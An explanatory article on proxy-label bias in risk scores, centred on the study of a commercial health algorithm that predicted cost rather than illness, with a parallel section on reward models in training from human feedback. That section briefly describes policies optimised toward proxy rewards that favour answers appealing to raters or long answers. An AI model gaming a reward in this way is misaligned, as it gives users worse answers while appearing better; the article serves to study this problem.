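# Biased proxy labels in decision models as a precedent for misspecified objectives in AI training

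## What is a proxy label, and what is its counterpart in training an AI system?

Hospitals use statistical models to pick patients for extra care, banks use them to decide on loans, and judges use them to help decide whom to detain before trial. Developers build these models from past cases, each of which needs a recorded outcome for the model to predict. Often the outcome they want was never recorded, so they train the model on one that was. For example, insurers record what they paid for a patient's care, which is not the same as how sick the patient was, and police record arrests, although many offenses never lead to one.

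Companies that train AI chatbots are in a similar position. They want good answers, but the data they can collect are people's opinions about which of two answers is better.

The *target* is what a model ought to predict or serve, such as illness or the real quality of an answer. Often nobody can observe it directly, so developers instead train the model on a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity such as medical cost or a rater's choice. *Label bias* is a systematic gap between the two that differs by group or by some feature of the case. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) applies the term more broadly to any label with measurement error, including random error. The narrower sense is more useful because random and systematic error have very different consequences.

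For example, a survey can record whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes, but not whether the person has the disease. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) assume that people without health insurance need worse symptoms before a doctor diagnoses them. Under that assumption, a model trained on diagnoses will understate uninsured people's risk, and a clinic that uses it to choose whom to test will miss more cases among them.

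### Why noise averages out and a gap does not

In an invented example, a clinic network has 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients, who each need $10,000 of care a year. Need is the target and recorded cost is the label. Suppose first that the billing is sloppy, so that each patient's recorded cost is $2,000 too high or $2,000 too low with equal probability. Each record is a poor guide to that patient's need, but the average over 1,000 patients will typically miss $10,000 by only about $60, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A model trained on these records correctly predicts roughly $10,000 for both groups.

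In a second case, the billing is still sloppy, but rural patients also live far from the clinics and skip some visits, so each of them generates $2,000 less in costs at the same level of need. The rural average is now about $8,000. It varies around that figure by about $200 with 100 rural patients and about $20 with 10,000, so more data makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the $2,000 error.

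The gap matters once somebody acts on the predictions. Suppose need varies between patients, and the network offers a dedicated nurse to everyone with a predicted cost above $12,000. A city patient qualifies when their need exceeds $12,000, but a rural patient qualifies only when it exceeds $14,000. Removing the home address from the model's inputs won't fix this if last year's costs stay in, because those costs carry the same shortfall. Checking the predictions against the records won't reveal the gap either. Rural patients with a predicted cost of $8,000 do cost $8,000 on average, so the model has good *calibration* for cost (people with the same score have the same average outcome). Finding the gap requires measuring need in some other way.

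Mikhaeil and colleagues work out the general case for linear regression. Write β for the coefficients that a regression would find if it could use the target. Then describe the measurement error, meaning label minus target, as depending partly on the predictors, with coefficients α, and partly on the target itself, with coefficient γ. A regression on the proxy label finds

$$(1+\gamma)\beta + \alpha$$

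where it should have found β. If the error is pure noise, α and γ are both zero and the regression gets the right answer on average. In the clinic example γ is zero and α has a single nonzero entry, minus $2,000 for living in the countryside.

The two coefficients cause different errors. If recorded costs understated everyone's need by a fifth, γ would be −0.2 and every prediction would shrink by a fifth, but the patients would stay in the same order, so a program that enrolls the top 3% would enroll the same people. A nonzero α can change the order, and therefore who gets a place when places are limited.

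Label bias can also make it a mistake to follow the common advice to give a model every available feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this advice is sound when the label has only independent random noise. But suppose two people have identical arrest records and one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person will probably offend less in future too. A model trained on arrests will still assign them the higher risk, because more police also means more future arrests. Leaving out the neighborhood therefore makes the model better at predicting crime, even though it becomes worse at predicting arrests.

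Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated offenses, which are hard to avoid because nobody has a data set of true offending. The same problem arises throughout the subject, since whether a feature helps or hurts depends on how it relates to the target, which is missing from the data. This may be why researchers long gave random label noise far more attention than label bias, an imbalance that *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out.

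Some faults in training data lie in the inputs rather than the labels. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a chest X-ray model that seemed to detect disease very well. When its developers looked at which parts of the images it relied on, they found that it was detecting the pen marks radiologists had drawn around the problems. A better label would not have helped, because the fault was in the images. His slides in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (Mullainathan, 2021) include a separate question for cases like the clinic: "Is the label the one you wanted?"

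### How a risk score turns into a decision

The clearest real example of the procedure is a commercial health care algorithm. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined it in *Science* in 2019 and found that it underrated the needs of Black patients. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) explains to economics students at MIT how the algorithm was built.

The developers start with a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. They choose a label for the model to predict, in this case total medical spending in the following year. They then fit a model that predicts the label from the claims, and its output for a new patient is the risk score. The health system automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment in a program of extra care. It refers patients above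 the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considers the score along with other information and whether the program would help. The score is therefore advice for most of the patients it flags, but it largely determines who is enrolled above the 97th percentile.

Choosing the label takes very little work compared with the other steps, but every later step depends on that choice. In Mullainathan's account, the algorithm did what its developers asked, and they chose cost because people in health care often treat the use of care and health itself as the same thing. This seems to be how such mistakes happen. The developers had come to treat cost and illness as interchangeable, so they never weighed one against the other.

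The same problem occurs outside medicine. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company wanted strong candidates, but the model favored those who resembled past hires, so it gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain." Rudner and Toner distinguish between the ideal specification (what designers want), the design specification (the objective they actually write into the system), and the revealed specification (what the system does). A proxy label is part of the design specification.

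Their brief also presents learning from human feedback as one way to avoid such problems. If designers can't write down what makes a summary good, they can have people judge summaries and train on the judgments. A person's judgment is probably a better measure of a summary's quality than any formula a programmer could write, but it is still a recorded quantity that stands in for the target.

### Training from human feedback

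Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model for tasks with no simple answer key, such as summarizing a text or writing a poem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the wider field, describes the steps. Developers collect prompts and obtain two answers to each. They show both answers to a rater and ask which is better. The rater can be a person or, more cheaply, another AI model. The record of the rater's choice is called a *preference label*.

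The developers then fit a *reward model*, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. Raters have only said which answer they prefer, though, and have given no scores, so something has to connect choices to scores. The usual connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and ≻ means "preferred to." The left side is the probability that a rater who sees x prefers the first answer to the second. On the right, r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Raising e to the power of a score, also written exp(score), always gives a positive number.

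The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and *RENEW* (2026) writes the same formula as a function of that difference. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 95% with a lead of three. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities, so a reward, unlike a cost in dollars, has no natural zero.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), and training lowers the total. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

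*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula assumes each answer has some underlying strength, which the raters' choices reflect with some noise. That noise is like the sloppy billing in the clinic example, but the formula has no term for a systematic error like the one affecting the rural patients. If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in 73% of comparisons, the fitted model will score the wrong answer about one point higher, and a million more comparisons by similar raters will leave that gap in place.

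Even random mistakes don't average out quite as neatly in preference labels as they do in costs. If raters would choose the better answer 80% of the time, and a tenth of the labels are swapped by accident, the recorded share falls to 74%. The better answer still wins, but its lead in score shrinks from about 1.4 points to about 1.0. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly swapped labels in a public set of human preferences. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward models' accuracy on pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap in score between chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for a larger one. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the scores still followed the length of the answers, and more closely than after training on clean labels. So a modest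 amount of noise is mostly harmless to the ranking, but a reward model with too little real signal may score answers by something superficial.

Differences between raters' labels often follow a pattern rather than being random, according to the research that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews. The term "label bias" is now used for preference labels as well as risk scores, as in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). Preference labels record what a rater preferred but not why.

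The last step has no equivalent in the clinic. The language model that the developers want to improve, called the *policy* in this setting (a rule for producing answers or actions), writes answers, and the reward model scores them. Training then changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with new answers.

| | Risk score in health care | Training from human feedback |
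|---|---|---|
| Target | Illness, or need for care | Real quality of an answer |
| Proxy label | Medical cost in the following year | A rater's choice between two answers |
| Who produces the label | Patients, doctors and insurers, as a by-product of ordinary care | Human or AI raters, for the purpose of training |
| What training optimizes | The accuracy of predicted costs | The accuracy of predicted choices, and after that the policy's score |
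| Who bears the harm | Sick people whose illness generates little cost | Users who get answers that appeal to raters but are worse |

### Rewarding A, predicting A

The concern behind both columns is much older than either procedure. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, published in 1975 by the management scholar Steven Kerr, describes organizations that reward one kind of behavior and are then disappointed when they don't get another. For instance, universities hope for good teaching but promote faculty for research.

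In the same year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in a paper on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. A teaching text from Lancaster University illustrates the point with a government that restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth. People who buy rings tend to marry and have children, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so the policy breaks the link between ring sales and births and does little to the birth rate. The remark became known as Goodhart's law, most often in the later wording that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart has called it "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*.

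Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted Kerr's title for their paper *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, replacing "Folly" with "Inequity" and "Rewarding" with "Predicting". They argue that algorithms trained to predict a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and scale it up, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

Kerr's professors respond to what the university rewards, and Goodhart's regularity breaks because people react to the policy. A risk score can be biased without anyone reacting to it. The rural patients in the clinic example may never hear that they have a score, yet the model underrates them from the day its developers fit it. A reward model starts out like the health care algorithm, with a record that stands in for something nobody recorded. But developers use it to train an AI system, which changes in whatever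 direction raises its reward, and that makes its use closer to Kerr's case. Researchers have studied biased risk scores in some detail and repaired a few of them, which raises the question of how much of that experience applies to reward models.

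## How did predicting medical costs bias an algorithm meant to find the sick?

Outside researchers rarely get to examine a commercial risk model. They may be able to compare its scores for different groups, but without its data and the label it was trained to predict, they have to guess why the scores differ. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one model's inputs and scores through a large academic hospital that used it. They could link both to records of how sick the patients turned out to be, and they knew that the model's label was total medical spending. Health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

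The hospital used the scores to select patients for a care management program, which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Such programs are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally they would go to the patients who would benefit most, but it is hard to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the program. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients who need the most care will also benefit the most, so they only have to predict need.

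The study uses data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital set the risk threshold at the 97th percentile for automatic identification and the 55th for referral to a doctor.

### Sicker at the same score

Average scores would not have revealed the bias. Black patients averaged the 52nd percentile of risk and White patients the 50th. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores, but that is only true when comparing equally sick patients. Black patients were sicker overall, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20 for White patients, a much bigger difference than two percentiles of risk would suggest.

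Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared patients with the same score. Their test is a form of calibration. Write R for the score, Y for some outcome, and W and B for the two groups. The score is unbiased with respect to Y if

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B]$$

where E means the average. In words, White and Black patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. The formula leaves open which outcome to use, and the study's main result depends on that choice.

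The model fails when judged by patients' health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, where automatic identification begins, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike, and it depends on doctors having recorded the diagnoses. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, which strongly suggest that Black patients' extra conditions were not trivial. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier clinical research links differences of that size to death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol.

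The program itself could also have distorted the comparison, since patients with high scores were more likely to get extra care and might have become healthier because of it. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

A simulation tested how the gap affected places in the program. It compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. It repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

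The 46.5% is better read as a measure of how large the gap was than as a forecast of what a fair model would do. The simulation relies on the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. It also only replaces White patients with Black ones, although there were presumably some very sick White patients below the threshold too. The study's retraining experiment, which produced smaller numbers, is a better guide to what another model would achieve.

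### Accurate about cost, biased about health

The same test gives a very different result when the outcome is cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with costs would have called the model well calibrated. If anything, it slightly underpredicted costs for Black patients, who cost 3 to 4 percent more than White patients with similar scores.

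Both results can be true because Black patients generated less spending than equally sick White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 less a year. Adjusting for the specific illnesses as well narrows the difference to $1,144, so the two groups' different conditions explain part of it, but not most.

Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 (an invented figure) to a patient's yearly costs, and Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of conditions. A White patient with four conditions then costs $8,000. A Black patient with four conditions costs $6,199 and would need about 4.9 conditions to reach $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly would give the same score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with 4.9, even though the Black patient is sicker by almost a whole condition. Making the model more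 accurate wouldn't help, since the example already assumes perfect accuracy.

The shortfall in spending on Black patients also doesn't show up in the raw totals. Black patients cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, but White patients with the same illnesses would have cost even more. Black patients also had more emergency visits and dialysis, and fewer outpatient visits, specialist appointments and inpatient operations.

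The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't prevent the bias because the previous year's costs were still included. Removing the home address doesn't help in the clinic example for the same reason. Adding race wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the model could have used it to correct the 3 or 4 percent error in predicted costs but would still have been predicting costs.

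Lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two other kinds of explanation. One is poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic, take time off work or find child care. The other is the relationship between Black patients and the health care system, including doctors' prejudices and patients' distrust. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues don't try to divide the $1,801 difference among these causes. Which cause matters most makes no difference to the bias in the scores, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to close the gap in care.

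### Three labels, three groups of patients

If the label caused the bias, changing only the label should change the outcome. To test this, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, and they used the same patients, inputs and training method for each, again leaving out race. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third.

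The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give those patients' share of total costs, avoidable costs and active conditions in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
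| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at finding the outcome it was built to predict, but none is bad at finding the others. The largest difference in the middle columns is 4.4 percentage points, so a development team that compared the models on accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of the three. However, the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

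The 14.1% comes from the new cost model, so it isn't directly comparable with the commercial model's 17.7%. The fair comparison is between the rows of the table, which differ only in the label. This makes the experiment stronger evidence about the cause than the gap in health at equal scores. Several faults in the model could explain that gap, such as too few Black patients in its training data, whereas in the experiment, replacing the label alone changed which patients were selected.

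The number of active conditions is still a proxy. Like the diabetes diagnoses, it probably misses some illness in people who get less care, so even the third model may understate the needs of some Black patients.

### How much did the doctors correct?

A defender of the original model could say that the score was only meant to start a conversation with a doctor, which is how it worked for most flagged patients. Automatic identification didn't guarantee enrollment either, because only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, while 3% scored above the top threshold.

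Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who enrolled with the groups that four simple rules would have picked. The first two rules kept the actual enrollment rate at each level of the score and changed only which patients got in. The other two did not use the original score and took the top 1.3% of patients by a new model's predictions.

| Who gets the places | Black share | Share of all active conditions |
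|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random patients at each score level | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the doctors' effect. The Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than in the random draw, a difference that could easily be due to chance by the study's own significance test. The enrolled patients also had no more illness than the random draw would have produced. Choosing the sickest patients at each score level would have covered almost twice as many active conditions.

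The table shows that the whole process, including the doctors' decisions, left the group about as it would have been if the places at each score level had been filled at random. This doesn't show that the doctors judged badly, because enrollment also depended on where a patient's practice was, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and whether their insurance coverage was unbroken, and the simulations leave out such factors.

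### The manufacturer's replication and the regulators

The study does not name the model or its maker. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the model as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

The researchers first contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the work on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 people with commercial insurance, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. That number is a total for the whole data set, so it is hard to compare with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital's top threshold. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, and the new data set was about 75 times as large as the first.

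The two sides then tried to fix the bias by replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

Some of that improvement was to be expected. It was measured by a count of active conditions, and the new label included a measure of health, which in the researchers' own experiments was a count of the same kind. A model trained partly on such a similar measure should do better on it. A smaller gap in blood pressure or blood sugar would have been more independent evidence. But the reduction is large, and the developers achieved it without a new algorithm or any data on race.

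The 2019 sources describe only plans for getting the repaired model into hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues write that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development. Scientific American reported the same month that the team was working with the developer. The 84% figure comes from tests on existing records, so it doesn't show that more Black patients got a nurse.

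On October 25, 2019, within a day or so of publication, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, Star Tribune reported. They called the results "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, relying on the Wall Street Journal, described the letter as the first step of an investigation.

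The same financial regulator later issued a memo with general guidance on AI. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, the memo makes insurers responsible for biased decisions even when another company supplies the tool. If a test shows a disproportionate effect on one group, insurers must look for a less biased alternative. However, the memo covers underwriting and pricing, not the selection of patients for a care program.

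UnitedHealth didn't dispute the findings. It said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care, which doctors and health systems can address.

### Was cost a mistake if the buyers wanted savings?

UnitedHealth's reply suggests a serious objection to calling this label bias. A proxy label is biased relative to some target, and the study takes that target to be health. But the hospital's target may have been spending. Its contracts for the patients in the study put it at financial risk for the cost of their care, and the care program existed partly to reduce those costs. Judging such algorithms by cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used ones, it measured their accuracy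 by how well they predicted cost. If the hospital's target was spending, the label matched it, and the racial gap was a regrettable side effect of a model that worked as intended.

Obermeyer and colleagues grant part of this. They call cost a reasonable choice, since the patients with the highest future costs could well be the ones who benefit most. But they cite evidence that care management programs increase spending on primary care and home health assistance, and save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that send people to the emergency room or the hospital. A program may save almost nothing by enrolling a patient whose condition is very expensive but stable. So even a buyer who cares only about money should want to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs.

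In the label experiment, the patients ranked highest by the avoidable-cost model accounted for 21.5% of all avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those ranked highest by the total-cost model. With the same number of places, the program could have targeted about 15% more preventable spending. Switching to the avoidable-cost label would also have raised the Black share of the group from 14.1% to 21.0%, slightly more than half of the way to the 26.7% that the health label gives. Total cost was thus a poor label even for a buyer who wanted only savings, and much of the racial gap came from choosing it.

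The company's sales material also weakens the objection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) quotes a sales sheet for Impact Pro in which the company promised to show which people need special programs and which programs are likely to improve their health. The sheet also referred to "clinical and financial returns." Hospitals that read the sheet would have had good reason to think they were buying a measure of need.

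The study didn't measure savings, so it doesn't prove that the avoidable-cost label would have saved more money. Some hospital stays will happen however many nurses a patient has. Wang and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of using predictions to make decisions, giving the example of a college that offers help to students who seem likely to drop out. A student who plans to move to another city has a high risk of leaving, but extra advice won't change that. Similarly, predicting who will end up in the hospital doesn't identify whom the program would keep out of it. All three labels rest on the original assumption that the neediest patients benefit most, which the experiment doesn't test.

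### How teams choose a label, and whose goal it serves

The industry seems to have settled on total cost in large part because it was convenient, even though avoidable cost served the industry's own purposes better. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health care needs, and that it is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning. Obermeyer (2024) testified to the US Senate that no data set contains a variable called "future health needs."

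Researchers call this step *problem formulation*, turning a vague concept into a specific variable that a model can predict from the available data. Obermeyer and colleagues, who take the idea from Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, suggest that the choice of label may be the most important decision in building a prediction algorithm, and the choice is especially difficult for health because there is no single correct way to measure it.

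Better measurement can't fully settle which label to choose. Switching from total cost to avoidable cost improves the model by the buyer's own standard. Switching from avoidable cost to active conditions raises the Black share of the top-ranked patients from 21.0% to 26.7%, but those patients then account for 18.2% of avoidable spending instead of 21.5%. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies and one that wants to treat the sickest people could choose different labels based on these results, and neither would be wrong. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch between a developer's goal and society's among the reasons a label can fail. For instance, the police may want to hand out as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads.

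Narayanan (2025) takes this line of thought further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* The essay is about decision-making algorithms in general and does not discuss the health care study. One of his examples is Amazon, which in 2016 chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency. The service reached White residents at over twice the rate of Black residents. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he doesn't think researchers can say how much disparity is acceptable or how far a company must go to make up for past injustice. He sees those as questions for democratic politics.

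The comparison with Amazon helps separate the two parts of the health care case. Amazon apparently wanted low delivery costs and measured delivery costs, so it had no wrong label to replace, and critics can object only to its goal. The hospital's cost label was wrong for both its financial goal and its patients' health, so part of the problem had a technical solution that both sides could accept. Critics who say the whole dispute is about whose goal counts overlook that part, though they have a point about the rest.

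Narayanan also doubts that institutions can state their goals in advance, as training a model requires. He draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators find out what they value by choosing between concrete policies. If nobody has settled the goal, the choice may fall to the engineers. Citing the same work by Passi and Barocas, Narayanan says the worst outcome is that they pick whatever is technically convenient. He proposes that institutions work out their goals while they build and evaluate a model, so that they can see what each option does in practice. For example, a hospital board may struggle to say in the abstract how it weighs savings against illness, but it could use the three-label table to compare three groups of patients and decide which one it would be prepared to defend.

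Researchers disagree more sharply about how much a new label can achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues think the results suggest that "label biases are fixable." Wang and colleagues reviewed eight prediction systems, including Impact Pro, and concluded that such systems share flaws that no technical change removes. They note that Optum's own white paper gives an R² of 0.295 for its cost model, so the model explains about 30% of the variation in patients' costs, and they doubt that this is accurate enough for decisions about people's care. They also object that hospitals need to rank patients only because places are scarce, and that a better ranking would not reduce the scarcity or Black patients' distrust of doctors.

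The experiment shows that the choice of label has a large effect on who gets the limited places, and changing the label takes very little effort. A new label won't create more places or make anyone trust a doctor. The low R² is less damaging than it sounds, because a model that predicts one person's bills poorly can still be useful for picking a group. The 3% of patients whom the total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending.

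Wang and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that developers should have to show a system is not harmful before anyone uses it, rather than leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. No patient could have discovered the bias in Impact Pro, because that took the scores and medical records of nearly 50,000 people, and few researchers ever get such access. The manufacturer had records for 3.7 million people and confirmed the problem once somebody asked.

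## When does a better label repair a decision model?

*Relabeling* means retraining a model on a label closer to the target while leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The manufacturer of Impact Pro could bring its label closer to illness without collecting new data, because it already had diagnoses for the people whose costs the model predicted. Relabeling is much harder when nobody has recorded a closer label, and it achieves less when the new label also differs systematically from the target.

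### Knee pain: a label that someone had to collect

Obermeyer and Mullainathan later studied knee osteoarthritis, a common joint disease, with three colleagues. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale in the team's test data. Radiologists usually grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4. Adjusting for that grade only reduced the gap to 9.7 points, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress, that knee surgery wouldn't help.

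But the grading system is decades old and was developed on White British patients, so it could be missing damage that causes pain in other people. The team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. They trained it on 25,049 observations of single knees from 2,877 patients and tested it on another 1,295 patients. Adjusting for the network's prediction reduced the racial gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43% of the gap, compared with 9% for the radiologists' grade. It also accounted for twice as much of the gap between income groups as the grade did, and 3.6 times as much of the gap between education groups.

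This is weaker evidence about labels than the three-label experiment on the hospital's data, where only the label changed. Here a network trained on pain is compared with radiologists' grades, so both the label and the grader differ. The network can also give finer scores than the radiologists' five-step scale allows. However, its scores still explained more of the pain than the radiologists' grades did when the team sorted them into five groups of the same sizes as the grades.

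The new label's benefit also depended on who was in the training data. When the team removed all Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size. So the network could explain about half as much of the gap without training on any Black patients, and doing better required examples from the group that the old measure had served badly.

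The better label was hard to get, so hospitals had not simply ignored it. According to slides on the study published by the National Academies, X-rays with a radiologist's reading are easy to find in any hospital, but X-rays matched with patients' own reports of pain are much rarer. The team had them because a publicly funded research project had surveyed thousands of people about their knees over several years. The slides describe the work that remained once the data existed as "a very straightforward ML problem."

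The choice of measure could affect treatment. The team simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement surgery if it has severe pain and severe damage. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. But the team didn't observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would have benefited.

### Arrests: no clean label to switch to

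No survey or blood test can establish who has committed a crime, so a developer who distrusts arrests as a label can't simply retrain the model on offenses. The developer can change the inputs instead. The earlier example of two people with identical arrest records, one in a heavily policed neighborhood, showed why leaving out the neighborhood can help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule that a feature should be dropped if, given the other features, its correlations with the proxy label and the target have opposite signs.

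Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simplified model of policing shows how large the effect can be. All quantities are in standard deviations from the average. Arrests depend on a person's behavior and on how heavily police patrol the neighborhood, each with a weight of 0.4, and otherwise on chance. Past and future behavior have a correlation of 0.4. If the neighborhood has no effect on behavior, their equations give the following results, where an error of 1.00 is what a model would get by predicting the average for everyone.

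| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on policing | Error for future arrests | Error for future behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arrests, with neighborhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Trained on arrests, without neighborhood | 0.22 | none | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Trained on behavior, if anyone could record it | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first model predicts arrests best of the three, but it predicts behavior worse than using no model at all. It gives policing a large positive weight, but the correct weight is slightly negative because people in heavily policed areas acquire the same record with fewer offenses. Leaving out the neighborhood reduces the error almost to that of the ideal model.

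The rule is cautious, since a feature can do harm even when both correlations are positive. Write Y for the target, Y′ for the proxy label, Z for the feature, X for the other features, and c for the weight that the model gives to Z. In the linear case, the general formula in the paper reduces to

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{with } Z} - \text{MSE}_{\text{without } Z} = c\,\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)\big]$$

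where MSE is the average squared error in predicting the target. In the example the first covariance is 0.31 and the second is −0.064, so the difference is positive and the feature does harm. But with a positive weight, the feature does harm whenever its covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the proxy. In the policing model the signs are opposite only while the neighborhood's effect on behavior is below about 0.09. Dropping the neighborhood continues to help until the effect reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

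Developers can calculate a feature's covariance with the proxy from their data, but they have to assume its covariance with the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, with real rearrests and simulated offenses. They tried different assumptions about how location relates to offending among people of the same age and arrest record. The model did better without location if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again, and better with it if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The data can't show which assumption is true, so people who disagree about the causes of crime can reasonably disagree about whether the model should include location.

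In health care, a model's selections can be checked against patients' later health. The same researchers trained two models to predict medical costs, using an artificial version of the hospital's data that its owners could release without exposing patients. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic information. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and more Black patients. A team that can measure the target for only a few hundred people may have too little data to train a model on it, but perhaps enough to choose between sets of inputs this way.

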